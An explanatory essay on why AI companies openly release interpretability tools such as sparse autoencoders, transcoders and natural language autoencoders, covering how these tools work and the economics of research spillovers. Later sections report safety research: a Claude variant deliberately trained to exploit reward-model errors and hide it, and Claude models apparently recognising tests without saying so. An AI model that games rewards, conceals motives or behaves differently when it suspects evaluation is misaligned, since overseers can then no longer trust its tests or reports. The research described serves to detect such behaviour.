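# Why AI developers release interpretability tools and research artifacts openly

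## Interpretability artifacts and the underinvestment argument

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) do this research themselves, and some of them release some of the results openly. Google DeepMind has published trained tools for inspecting its Gemma models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published code for tracing how a model reaches an answer. These are interpretability artifacts, meaning trained weights, code, datasets or hosted tools that other researchers can use, as distinct from papers that report findings.

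Since about 1960, economists have expected private firms to spend too little on research whose benefits go to outsiders. On that view, it is surprising that a company would pay for such research and give the results to everyone, including competitors. Whether it is surprising depends on what an artifact costs, who can use it and what the company gets back.

### Why a model's activations are hard to read

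A language model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can print out every activation, but there are no labels showing what the numbers mean.

Researchers first looked for single neurons (positions in the list) that matched single concepts, such as a neuron that fired whenever the text concerned cats. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that has surveyed the field's methods, they soon learned that no such neurons existed. A concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. For example, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. This lets a model with tens of thousands of neurons represent millions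 of concepts, but it also leaves too many combinations for anyone to sort by hand.

A combination of neurons is a direction in the space of possible activations. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the paper that accompanied DeepMind's release, cites several lines of evidence that a large part of a model's activations is a sum of a few meaningful directions at a time, drawn from a very large set. If so, researchers have to find that set without knowing in advance which directions it contains.

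### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. These entries are usually called features, and ideally each one matches a concept that a person would recognise. Lieberum and colleagues instead call the entries "latents" and keep "feature" for the concepts that the model itself is supposed to use, because the match between the two is a hypothesis.

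The SAE rewrites the activations in three steps. First, the encoder multiplies them by a table of learned weights and adds a learned constant, which gives every feature a score. Next, the SAE sets each score that falls below its feature's learned threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Finally, the decoder multiplies each remaining feature's direction by its score, then adds the results together with another learned constant. The sum should be close to the original activations.

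Suppose an invented model has three neurons and a dictionary of four features, and a token's activations are (3, 4, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, this example omits the constants, sets every threshold at 4, and has the encoder score each feature by multiplying the activations by that feature's own direction, number by number, and adding the products.

| Feature | Direction | Score | Score after the threshold |
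|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| chair | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 3.0 | 0 |
| bread | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.2 | 0 |
| rain | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0 | 0 |

"Chair" and "bread" score fairly high mostly because they share neurons with "cat", and the threshold removes them. The decoder then multiplies the cat direction by 5 and gets (3, 4, 0). This matches the original, except that the original has a 1 on the third neuron.

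Training pushes the SAE to make this leftover error small while using few features. The quantity it minimises in Gemma Scope is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

where x is the original activation vector, x̂ the rebuilt one, f(x) the list of scores after the threshold, and the last term the number of scores that are not zero, multiplied by a penalty λ that the researchers choose. In the example the squared error is 1 and one feature is active, so with λ = 1 the loss is 2. The right mixture of cat, chair and bread would rebuild (3, 4, 1) exactly, but three active features would then cost 3, and the single cat wins. With λ = 0.1 the exact mixture costs 0.3 against 1.1 and the cat alone loses. There is no correct value of λ. Lieberum and colleagues therefore trained several SAEs for each place in the model, from sparse to generous, and left the choice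 to the user.

An SAE's features come without names. People, or another language model, look at the passages that activate a feature and then propose a name for it, and much of the doubt about the method concerns this step. Lieberum and colleagues call SAEs "an immature technique", say that researchers have no agreed measure of an SAE's quality, and list among the open problems whether SAEs find a model's "true" concepts at all. Astral Codex Ten's account of 2024 and 2025 is more pessimistic. It reports that different teams found different features in the same model, that a feature that seemed to mean "God" also activated on text with no logical connection to religion, and that attempts to use SAEs for practical jobs such as lie detection generally did no better than simpler methods. Companies are therefore giving away something expensive whose value is uncertain, and both facts matter to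 the economic argument.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes the model's state at one point. To study how the model gets from that point to the next, researchers use a transcoder, a technique that Lieberum and colleagues take from a 2024 paper by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the output of one component of the model from that component's input. The component is usually the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. Because the transcoder makes its prediction through a few active features, it serves as a readable stand-in for the component. Researchers can then trace which features at an early layer feed which features at a later one.

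An attribution graph puts those answers together for one prompt. Its points are the features that were active, and its lines show which of them influenced other features or the output. Suppose someone asks a model which language people speak in the country whose capital is Lima. A graph could show a "Lima" feature feeding a "Peru" feature, which in turn feeds "Spanish", or it could show that the model skipped the middle step. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) claims only that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps behind an output. The company's software lets a user test a graph by changing a feature's value and running the model again to see whether the answer changes. For Gemma models, the software uses transcoders that DeepMind trained for Gemma Scope, so one company's free artifact already depends on another's.

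### Costly to train, nearly free to copy

Training one small SAE takes little computing power, but training a suite that covers a whole model takes a lot because there are so many sites to cover. The Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters has 42 layers, and Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs at three sites in each. For every site, they ran the model on at least 4 billion tokens of text and recorded its activations. Recording 8 billion tokens at a single site of this model fills about 100 tebibytes of disk, since each token produces more than 3,000 numbers. They stored the activations because they estimated that rerunning the model for each new SAE would typically have cost at least ten times as much. The whole project took over a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, which few university groups could afford.

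The finished SAEs are files that the licence lets anyone download, change and reuse if they give credit, so a second user pays almost nothing.

An SAE works only on the model whose activations it was trained on and on close relatives of that model. Lieberum and colleagues found, for example, that SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma worked almost as well on the version tuned for conversation. Using an SAE requires running the model and reading its activations. Outsiders can do this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but not with a closed model, which the company keeps on its own computers and offers only as a service. Lieberum and colleagues give this as one reason outsiders had found it hard to build on earlier SAE work, much of which concerned proprietary models. A company that wants outsiders to use its interpretability tools therefore needs an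 open-weight model to build them for, either its own or another developer's.

### Why economists expect too little research

The underinvestment argument goes back to Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow, two economists who worked with the RAND Corporation. Nelson published "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research" in 1959. Arrow gave the argument its general form in "Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention" (1962), where he treated invention as the production of information and asked how well a market handles information as a product.

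Using information does not use it up. The first use may be very expensive because it includes the cost of discovery, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a study of American support for computing research, puts the cost of each further use at next to nothing. People may need training before they can use an idea, but that cost does not rise with the number of times they use it. Arrow concluded that if copying is free, the best price for existing information is zero, since any higher price turns away somebody who would have gained from it. SAE files fit this description of information about as well as anything can.

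It is also difficult to keep information from people who have not paid. Arrow pointed out that a single buyer can reproduce it and break the seller's monopoly, that using it in production reveals at least part of it, and that employees who change firms take it with them. Even an honest sale involves a paradox, because the buyer cannot judge what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has it for free. The National Research Council adds that just knowing something can be done is a good step towards learning how. Goods that can be reused without loss and are costly to withhold from people who have not paid are called public goods, and missile defence is a typical example.

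Patents are the standard remedy for underinvestment, but they work unevenly. The National Research Council judged them very important in pharmaceuticals and less so in computing. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006), Nelson admitted that he had assumed nobody could patent natural phenomena, and that later practice had proved him wrong. He still thought patenting them was a bad idea.

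For interpretability, exclusion is hard for methods and easy for artifacts. Once somebody has published how to train an SAE, any laboratory with enough computers can train one, but a company can keep its own trained weights on its servers indefinitely. A company that publishes an artifact has therefore chosen to. Nelson's position survives this better than one might expect. In a 1997 book review, *A Science Funding Contrarian*, in Issues in Science and Technology, he held that reuse without loss is a sufficient argument by itself, because society loses something, perhaps a great deal, whenever someone succeeds in keeping others from using fundamental knowledge.

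The benefits of research that a firm cannot capture go to others as spillovers. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998), spillovers raise the social return on research "without increasing the private rate of return". Arrow's example is a metal that turns out to resist heat. The discoverer might charge those who use the metal in hot places, but is unlikely to collect from an inventor whom the result encourages to test related metals, or from that inventor's customers. The loss is therefore greatest for basic research, whose output is mainly an input to further research. Nelson adds that the range of inventions basic research makes possible is unpredictable but often large. An SAE suite is also an input to research, since people mostly want it for what they can learn by using it. If the suite eventually helps to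 catch deceptive or faulty AI systems, some of the benefit will go to people who never bought anything from the company that paid for it.

A firm compares the cost of research with its own gain, so it won't fund a project that costs 10 and brings the firm 6 and everybody else 30. Economists call the result underinvestment, meaning that spending stops while further research would still be worth more to society than it costs. Arrow thought that risk makes this worse, since nobody can predict what research will yield and nobody will insure it (a firm insured against failure would have less reason to succeed). Secrecy gives a firm a reason to fund research by letting it keep more of the value, but Arrow also saw that, to the extent this works, other people use the discovery too little. Free release spreads the discovery but, on the face of it, leaves nobody with a reason to pay for the research.

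Proponents of the argument acknowledge its limits. The National Research Council describes cases in which competition produces too much research because firms duplicate one another's work to take a rival's customers, crowd into the same promising field, or pay heavily to be first by a few months. AI developers race to release new models in much the same way, so they could well be overspending on AI research as a whole while underspending on interpretability, which benefits a rival's customers as much as their own. The Council also notes that commercial pressure tends to pull research money towards existing products.

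### Companies that pay and give away

Terence Kealey, a British biochemist, took companies' funding of basic research as proof that the underinvestment argument is wrong. The Cato Institute's *End Government Science Funding* makes the same case, arguing that companies "fund pure science very generously" and that those that do perform better. In one study it cites, of the ten largest Japanese drug companies in 1981, each company earned 19 percent a year on its own research and the equivalent of 33 percent on the research of the other nine. The Institute does not consider this free riding, because only scientists who do research themselves can use other people's, and a company must pay to keep such scientists.

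Nelson, reviewing Kealey's book, drew the opposite conclusion from the same sort of fact, since one would expect a public good to benefit firms other than the funder. He thought business support for basic research "limited and fragile", and pointed to the large electronics companies, which had cut or abandoned theirs once global competition let rivals profit from results that leaked out. The National Research Council found no conflict between the theory and the existence of corporate science. Economists had never claimed that firms would do no basic research, and the fact that firms do some does not show that they do enough.

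On this point Nelson and the Council seem to be right. The Japanese figures, taken at face value, show spillovers larger than the private return, and the need to employ scientists explains why firms do some research but doesn't show that they do the right amount. But neither side was considering quite this case, because the drug companies lost knowledge to their rivals in the ordinary course of business, while DeepMind posted files it could have kept. Either the release benefits the company in a way the simple argument leaves out, or people inside the company are willing to pay for a benefit that goes to others. In the first case, the private return is higher than it looks and the underinvestment is smaller. In the second, the releases will last as long as those people's budget does.

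## What companies have released and what they have kept

Nearly all the interpretability tools and artifacts that companies have released work on models whose weights are already public. Google DeepMind built two large suites of tools for Gemma, its open-weight family, and Alibaba built one for its Qwen models. Anthropic offers Claude only as a service, and the tools it has released run on models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. For Claude itself, outsiders get papers and some finished examples.

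### DeepMind's two suites for Gemma

DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024. Its main release holds more than 400 SAEs, mostly because DeepMind decided to cover two models completely, Gemma 2 2B with 26 layers and Gemma 2 9B with 42. Each layer has SAEs at three sites: the output of the attention component, which moves information between tokens; the output of the MLP; and the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. With two dictionary sizes at each site, that makes 408 SAEs. DeepMind added others at selected layers, some with about a million features each, and three for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Counting the versions with different levels of sparsity, the total is above 2,000. Lieberum and colleagues put the number of features in the main release at over 30 million, though they expect many of them to overlap.

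They wanted to cover every layer because circuit analysis, which traces a computation through the model, needs a readable description at each step. Earlier work applying sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to modern models had mostly looked at a single layer.

Full coverage took a great deal of computing power, and DeepMind saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is a little over a million gigabytes). SAEs are so small that they train faster than ordinary storage can supply data. Lieberum and colleagues calculate that training a single SAE on the 9-billion-parameter model without delays means reading more than a gibibyte from disk every second, so they built a system of servers that let several training jobs share one stream of data. They write that their main goal was to help the wider safety and interpretability communities understand interpretability and use it to make models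 safer.

DeepMind announced the successor on 19 December 2025. The technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), describes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 at all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each size has a base version and a version tuned for conversation, so the suite covers ten models. The first suite covered only three layers of its largest model and three layers of one chat model. Google DeepMind's announcement, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as before, and over one trillion trained parameters. The tools therefore have more than ten times as many parameters as the ten Gemma models, which total about 89 billion. DeepMind believes this is the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory.

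Part of the growth comes from new kinds of tool. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer. McDougall and colleagues found, as Anthropic had, that this design gives simpler attribution graphs than a separate transcoder for each layer. But it needs weights for every pair of layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the parameters. This is presumably why DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest model sizes. For every size, it also released crosscoders, which are used to find features spread over several layers, but it limited them to four layers per model.

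To make SAEs for the chat versions, DeepMind took users' prompts from two public datasets, had the Gemma models answer them, and continued training the base models' SAEs on the resulting activations. The company offers these SAEs for studying jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), refusals, and cases where a model's written reasoning differs from its internal state. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team writes that it hopes the suite will be useful to others, although it has itself "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs".

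### Anthropic's tools for other companies' models

On 29 May 2025, Anthropic released a circuit-tracing library that draws an attribution graph for any prompt on a supported model. Users can test, annotate and share the graphs. Anthropic used the library to study multi-step reasoning and multilingual behaviour in Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. It also published graphs it had not yet analysed and invited others to look for circuits in them.

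The library runs only on open-weight models, so it doesn't run on Claude, even though Anthropic's best-known results with the method are about Claude Haiku 3.5. Outsiders can see some of those results on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools. In June 2025, visitors could enter any text and get a graph of Gemma 2 2B in a few seconds (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). For Claude Haiku 3.5, they could explore the graphs from Anthropic's paper but couldn't enter their own text.

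Anthropic said it released the tools to make it easier for the broader community to study what happens inside language models, since understanding of the models lags far behind their capabilities. Its other reason was that it looked forward to extensions that would improve the tools.

On 7 May 2026, the company again published results on Claude but released tools for other models. Both concerned the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes an activation in sentences, whereas an SAE uses a list of features. An NLA consists of two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to the original.

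*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) evaluates natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic released the training code, trained NLAs for "popular open models", and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the open models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Anthropic says in its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), that it wants to support further development and let other researchers get hands-on experience.

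These tools take far less computing power to train than a release like Gemma Scope. For Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. In that time, the NLA went from recovering 38% of the variation in the activations to recovering 71%. Many university groups could rent that much computing power, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the same process may be prohibitively expensive for the largest models.

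### Releases from Alibaba, OpenAI, Meta and Goodfire

Qwen (2026), Alibaba's model team, announced Qwen-Scope on 30 April 2026. The paper, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), describes 14 groups of SAEs for seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. The models have 272 layers in total, with two SAEs per layer, for 544 SAEs. The suite covers many models but only the residual stream, so it includes fewer kinds of site than DeepMind's.

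The Qwen team's stated purpose also differs. It argues that interpretability should become part of model development, as a way to control, check and improve models. In one example, a Qwen model answering an English prompt began to mix in Chinese. The team ranked the SAE's features by how strongly they were active, found one for Chinese, and suppressed it, after which the answer stayed in English. The team also used features to estimate how much benchmarks overlap, detect toxic text, write safety training examples, and train a model not to repeat itself endlessly.

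Anthropic used its NLAs to investigate nearly the same fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English, which led researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. Alibaba presents such work as product development, while Anthropic presents it as part of a safety assessment. A developer would want to fix the fault in either case, so a company's stated purpose is weak evidence of what it gains from the research.

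OpenAI has released tools for models far removed from its products. Its downloadable SAEs from 2024 are for GPT-2, a 2019 model. Lieberum and colleagues mention its larger SAE work from that year among research on proprietary models. In November 2025 OpenAI published research on weight-sparse transformers, which are trained so that most of their internal connections are zero and the rest are easier to follow. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia worked with OpenAI on a tool for browsing one of these models, which OpenAI had trained only on Python code. They warn that nobody has fully validated the work. Outsiders evidently have the model as well as the tool, because two researchers, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim, are setting single weights in it to zero to learn what each one does.

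Researchers at Meta have also published transcoders. Lin and colleagues report that Michael Hanna, one of the developers of Anthropic's library, and Zheng Zhao of Meta extended the library to load them. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* describes SAEs that Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, released for two Meta models. The same SAEs power Ember, Goodfire's service for finding and adjusting features, so the company gave away part of its own product.

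| Release | Date | Models covered | Licence | Stated scale or cost | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (DeepMind) | August 2024 | All layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, selected layers of 27B | CC-BY-4.0 | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; about 20 pebibytes of activations | Help safety and interpretability researchers |
| Circuit-tracing library (Anthropic) | May 2025 | Open-weight models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B | Open source | Software only | Make models easier to study; encourage extensions |
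| Gemma Scope 2 (DeepMind) | December 2025 | All layers of Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B, base and chat | CC-BY-4.0 | About 110 petabytes of data; over 1 trillion parameters | Study complex and potentially harmful behaviour |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | April 2026 | All layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Open source | 14 groups of SAEs | Interpretability research and practical model development |
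| Natural language autoencoders (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Open models, including Gemma 3 27B | Public code and weights | 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips for Gemma 3 27B | Further development; hands-on experience |

The companies' figures for the resources they used are hard to compare because they measure different things: computing power in one case, storage and parameters in another, and chip time in a third. None is in money, and none includes salaries. They show that the Gemma Scope suites were large projects, but not what share of DeepMind's budget went into them.

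### Which layers are open

A company can release some parts of its interpretability work and withhold others. These parts are the paper reporting the findings, the code that produced them, the tool's trained weights, the activations used to train the tool, a hosted version of the tool that runs in a browser, and the language model under study. The table shows how open DeepMind's and Anthropic's releases are for each part.

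| Layer | DeepMind's tools on Gemma | Anthropic's tools on open models | Anthropic's tools on Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Open | Open | Open |
| Code | Open: tutorials and supporting code | Open | Open method, but outsiders have no model to run it on |
| Trained weights of the tool | Open | Open | Closed |
| Activations | Not published, but anyone can recompute them | Not published, but anyone can recompute them | Closed |
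| Hosted tool | Open | Open | Finished examples only |
| Studied model | Downloadable | Downloadable | Available as a service, without activations |

Access to stored activations matters less than their position in the table suggests, because anyone who has Gemma can produce them for whatever text they want to study. Downloading DeepMind's 20 pebibytes of activations would also take about eight months at a gibibyte per second.

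DeepMind and the Qwen team haven't released the text they used to train their SAEs, so outsiders can recompute activations on other text but can't repeat the training exactly. DeepMind trained the first Gemma Scope on text from the same distribution as the first Gemma models' training data, and it tested some of the SAEs with prompts from the data it had used to tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The Qwen team trained on samples of its in-house training data.

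An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much the choice of training text can matter for a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The company trained a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in the reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The variant had learned of these errors from invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. AI agents then had to find the cause of its odd behaviour. Bricken and colleagues found, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount, that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on text that did not. An SAE tends to miss concepts that were rare in its training text, and users of a released suite don't know exactly which texts the developer chose.

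A tool and the model it describes usually have different licences. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) lists the terms for everything it used. Gemma Scope 2 is under CC-BY-4.0, which requires little more than credit, while the Gemma models are under Google's own terms of use and the Llama models under Meta's community licences. An SAE is of little use without its model, so the stricter terms apply to most of what a researcher would do with it. Qwen 3 is under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, so researchers who use it have fewer conditions to check.

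Files can also be available without a clear licence. For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the same study used cross-layer transcoders published under the account name mntss. It lists the author's permission for these, while its other entries name a licence. Informal permission may be enough for academic work, but a company building a product on such files would need firmer permission.

### What stays inside the companies

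The clearest case of an artifact kept private is Anthropic's set of tools for Claude. Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them, partly to find out whether the models suspected they were being tested without saying so. On a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, the NLAs' descriptions showed signs of such suspicion 16 percent of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26 percent of problems on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and under 1 percent in real conversations from users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

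Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using these percentages only to compare one test with another, since the NLA's output can include false details and nobody has calibrated the measure. The difference between tests and real use still matters for how much anyone should trust the safety evaluations that companies publish. Outsiders have no tool for checking that difference, because the released NLAs are for other models.

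Anthropic can't release an NLA for Claude as long as it keeps Claude's weights private. An NLA's verbalizer starts as a complete copy of the model it describes, and its reconstructor starts as a copy of that model's earlier layers, so publishing an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 would amount to publishing a modified Claude Opus 4.6.

An SAE does not contain the model it was trained on, so Anthropic could publish the SAEs it has trained on Claude without releasing Claude. But outsiders could do little with them, because Claude's public service returns text and not activations. Publishing them would also reveal the size of Claude's activations, a detail of its design, because each direction in an SAE has the same number of entries. Alibaba lists this size for every model in Qwen-Scope, but this reveals nothing new because those models are already public.

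A company could get around both obstacles by running the tool itself. Outsiders would send prompts to a website and receive graphs or descriptions of Claude's activations, while the weights stayed on the company's computers. Neuronpedia already works this way for Gemma. A company might refuse to run NLAs for outsiders because of the computation required, since NLAs write about 500 tokens for each activation they read and become impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. That reason is weaker for SAEs, which need only a few simple operations per activation.

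The fact that Claude's weights are closed explains only some of what Anthropic keeps private. A company might also worry that public interpretability tools for its main product would help rivals copy it, help attackers get past its safeguards, or reveal embarrassing features. These are guesses, since Anthropic's announcements of the circuit-tracing library and the NLAs give reasons for sharing the tools but not for sharing them only for other developers' models.

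It is harder to say what DeepMind has kept. Both of its suites cover Gemma, and neither covers Gemini, the family of models that Google sells. The public record does not show whether DeepMind has trained comparable dictionaries for Gemini and kept them private, or has never trained them, in which case Gemma Scope would be close to all of its work of this kind. The difference matters for judging how generous the releases are.

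Outsiders can check claims about Gemma more fully than claims about Claude. Anyone who doubts a finding about a Gemma feature can download the model and the SAE, run the same prompt and change the feature. With Claude, outsiders may be unable to reproduce even experiments that need no internal access. In one of the NLA case studies, the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, the user asked for a random odd number, and the model answered 42. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the experiment depends on the exact sampling settings and "appears non-replicable on the public API", the interface customers use to access Claude.

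The same limit applies to Anthropic's main evidence that NLAs are useful. In the test with the deliberately misaligned Haiku variant, agents with NLAs but no access to the training data found the hidden motivation 12 to 15 percent of the time. Agents without NLAs found it less than 3 percent of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. The release includes neither the Claude NLAs nor the misaligned Claude, so an outsider who wants to test the result has to train a misaligned open model and build an NLA for it with Anthropic's code.

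Some outsiders already work this way. Lin and colleagues describe how Zach Goldfine, while learning interpretability through a course, made a draft replication of Anthropic's paper on emotion concepts using six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. If a finding appears in all six, it is probably not peculiar to Claude. If it appears in none, Anthropic could be wrong or small models could lack what Claude has, and only Anthropic can tell which.

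## When it pays a firm to give research away

A company that has trained a set of SAEs can sell it, keep it secret or give it away. Firms seldom earn much by selling knowledge. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, reviewed studies going back decades and found that licensing income is usually tiny compared with what innovating companies earn from their own operations. Patents offer weak protection outside a few industries, and technology contracts are complicated and hard to monitor. Harhoff and colleagues therefore compare only keeping knowledge secret and giving it away.

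Harhoff and colleagues write about "users", meaning firms that develop something for their own use, such as a factory that improves its machinery. An AI developer that builds tools to inspect its own models is a user in this sense. Such a firm can usually keep an invention secret only for a short time. Harhoff and colleagues cite a 1985 study of 100 American firms by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that the details of a new product or process generally reached rivals within about a year. So for many inventions, the choice is between giving the knowledge away now and having rivals learn it fairly soon. This applies better to interpretability methods than to trained weights, which are easy to keep secret.

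### Altruistic, free and selective release

A firm's release is altruistic if the firm makes it for the sake of others and expects to end up worse off. Free revealing is a broader term that covers releases made for any motive. Harhoff and colleagues define it as voluntarily giving up all intellectual property rights to information and making it available to everyone interested without direct payment. Recipients may still have to spend money to use the information, just as a user of Gemma Scope needs a computer that can run Gemma. Users must credit DeepMind under its licence, so the Gemma Scope release falls slightly short of the strict definition, but it is free revealing in every other way.

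Selective revealing means giving away part of what one knows and protecting the rest. Joachim Henkel studied it among firms that work on embedded Linux, the versions of the Linux operating system that run inside devices. Linux's licence, the GPL, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to make the source code available to recipients. Henkel's working paper *Patterns of Free Revealing*, based on a survey with 268 valid responses, reports that firms routinely found ways to protect their code while complying with the licence, and that they revealed 49 percent of it on average. *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006), which draws on the same survey, reports that firms also contributed many developments they had no duty to share, and that other firms gave them informal help in return.

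AI companies release these tools on free terms but only for some models, so the tools for Gemma are public and any tools for Gemini are not. Neither fact settles whether the releases are altruistic. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) attributes AI firms' openness to "strategic market openness", a move in the competition for technological leadership. Foster also reports a harsher view, that much of this openness is "open washing", which makes a company look ethical while it withholds what real openness would require. He still expects outsiders to gain from the competition, and self-interested releases can be as useful to them as altruistic ones.

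Firms revealed useful knowledge to competitors long before there was software. Between 1850 and 1875, ironmakers in England's Cleveland district kept building taller furnaces and blowing hotter air into them, which saved energy. The economist Robert Allen found that some ironmakers published their designs and performance figures, or presented them at meetings of professional societies. He suggested that the reputation this earned might have made up for lost profit. Secrecy would also have been expensive, since the contractors and consulting engineers who knew the designs worked for one firm after another. An improvement might also have suited the innovator's own plant or district better than others, so that its spread raised the innovator's profits.

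Customers can also push firms towards openness. Henkel, Schoeberl and Alexy (2014) studied makers of embedded components, who had always kept the source code of their drivers closed (drivers are programs that let an operating system work with hardware). As Linux grew more important, customers began to expect the code. The makers' experience of releasing some of it led them to release more, and they eventually competed on openness. Something similar may be starting among open-weight models. Alibaba released Qwen-Scope four months after DeepMind's second suite, and developers choosing between Qwen and Gemma can now compare the inspection tools as well as the models. But two companies are too few to show that customers' expectations are the cause.

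### What a firm can still gain from open research

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) lists several gains that firms would still get from research even if they gave up trade secrets and patents: lead time, absorptive capacity, complementary assets and the chance for researchers to show their skill. The simplest version of the underinvestment argument leaves these out, because it assumes that a firm loses the whole value of a discovery once others can use it. Some of these gains explain only why a firm would do the research, while others explain why it would release the results.

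Lead time is the period when only the originator of an idea uses it, because copying takes effort even when nobody forbids it. Anthropic had this advantage with natural language autoencoders, which it used in its audits of Claude before publishing the method. Lead time does not give a firm a reason to release its research, but it means the firm gives up less by doing so, since it has already had some exclusive use.

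A firm can benefit from sharing research after a delay, as IBM did with copper wiring in computer chips. IBM was the first to develop a process for making chips with copper connections instead of aluminium, which improved performance considerably. It kept the process to itself at first, then gradually shared more of it with equipment suppliers and rivals. Harhoff and colleagues explain that IBM needed new machinery to produce at scale, and suppliers would build such expensive machinery only if they could sell it to the whole industry. They quote a researcher, Lim, who said the strategy was feasible only after IBM had established its lead, because otherwise another firm might have used the knowledge to beat it to market.

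Absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to use outside research, which it builds by doing research itself. Bostrom credits the idea to a 1989 paper by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal. The Cato Institute's argument about Japanese drug companies relies on the same idea, which would also explain why an AI developer employs interpretability researchers even if it expects their results to leak. Absorptive capacity also affects how much a release helps rivals. A rival with no interpretability team can do little with a suite of SAEs, so the firms that gain most from DeepMind's files are probably the few that could have trained their own.

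A complementary asset is something a firm owns that becomes more valuable when an idea spreads or is used. In Bostrom's example, a mining company invents a way to extract previously inaccessible ore. It profits from its own deposits even if every other mine copies the technique, though usually less than if the others had to pay for it. A software firm may likewise give away a program and sell technical support. For an AI developer, the obvious complementary asset is the model that the interpretability tools work with.

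Researchers like to publish because it shows other employers what they can do, and Bostrom thinks this matters most to the most talented young people, who have the most to gain from being noticed. An employer who wants to hire them therefore has a reason to let them publish "quite independent of any altruistic concern". Economists have tried to use scientists' pay to measure how much they value being able to publish.

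Firms may also publish with competitors in mind. Jansen (2012) models a firm that influences a competitor's expectations about it by choosing whether to reveal its technology or keep it secret. An AI company that publishes tools with a trillion parameters in total also shows that it had computing power to spare for them. No laboratory has given this as a reason for publishing, though one would be unlikely to say so.

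### A rule for making and releasing

These gains and losses fit into a simple rule. Let V be what an artifact is worth to the company for its own use, C the cost of making it, S the company's gain from releasing it, L its loss from rivals' use and from misuse, and P the cost of preparing the release, which includes documentation, legal review and support. The company should release the artifact if S is greater than L + P. It should make the artifact in the first place if

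$$V + \max(0,\; S - L - P) > C$$

The "max" is there because a company that would lose by releasing can choose not to, so the net gain from release never counts as less than zero. The table shows three invented cases in which C is 10 and P is 1.

| Case | V | S | L | S − L − P | V plus any net gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 | Made and released |
| B | 12 | 3 | 8 | −6 | 12 | Made and kept |
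| C | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 | Never made |

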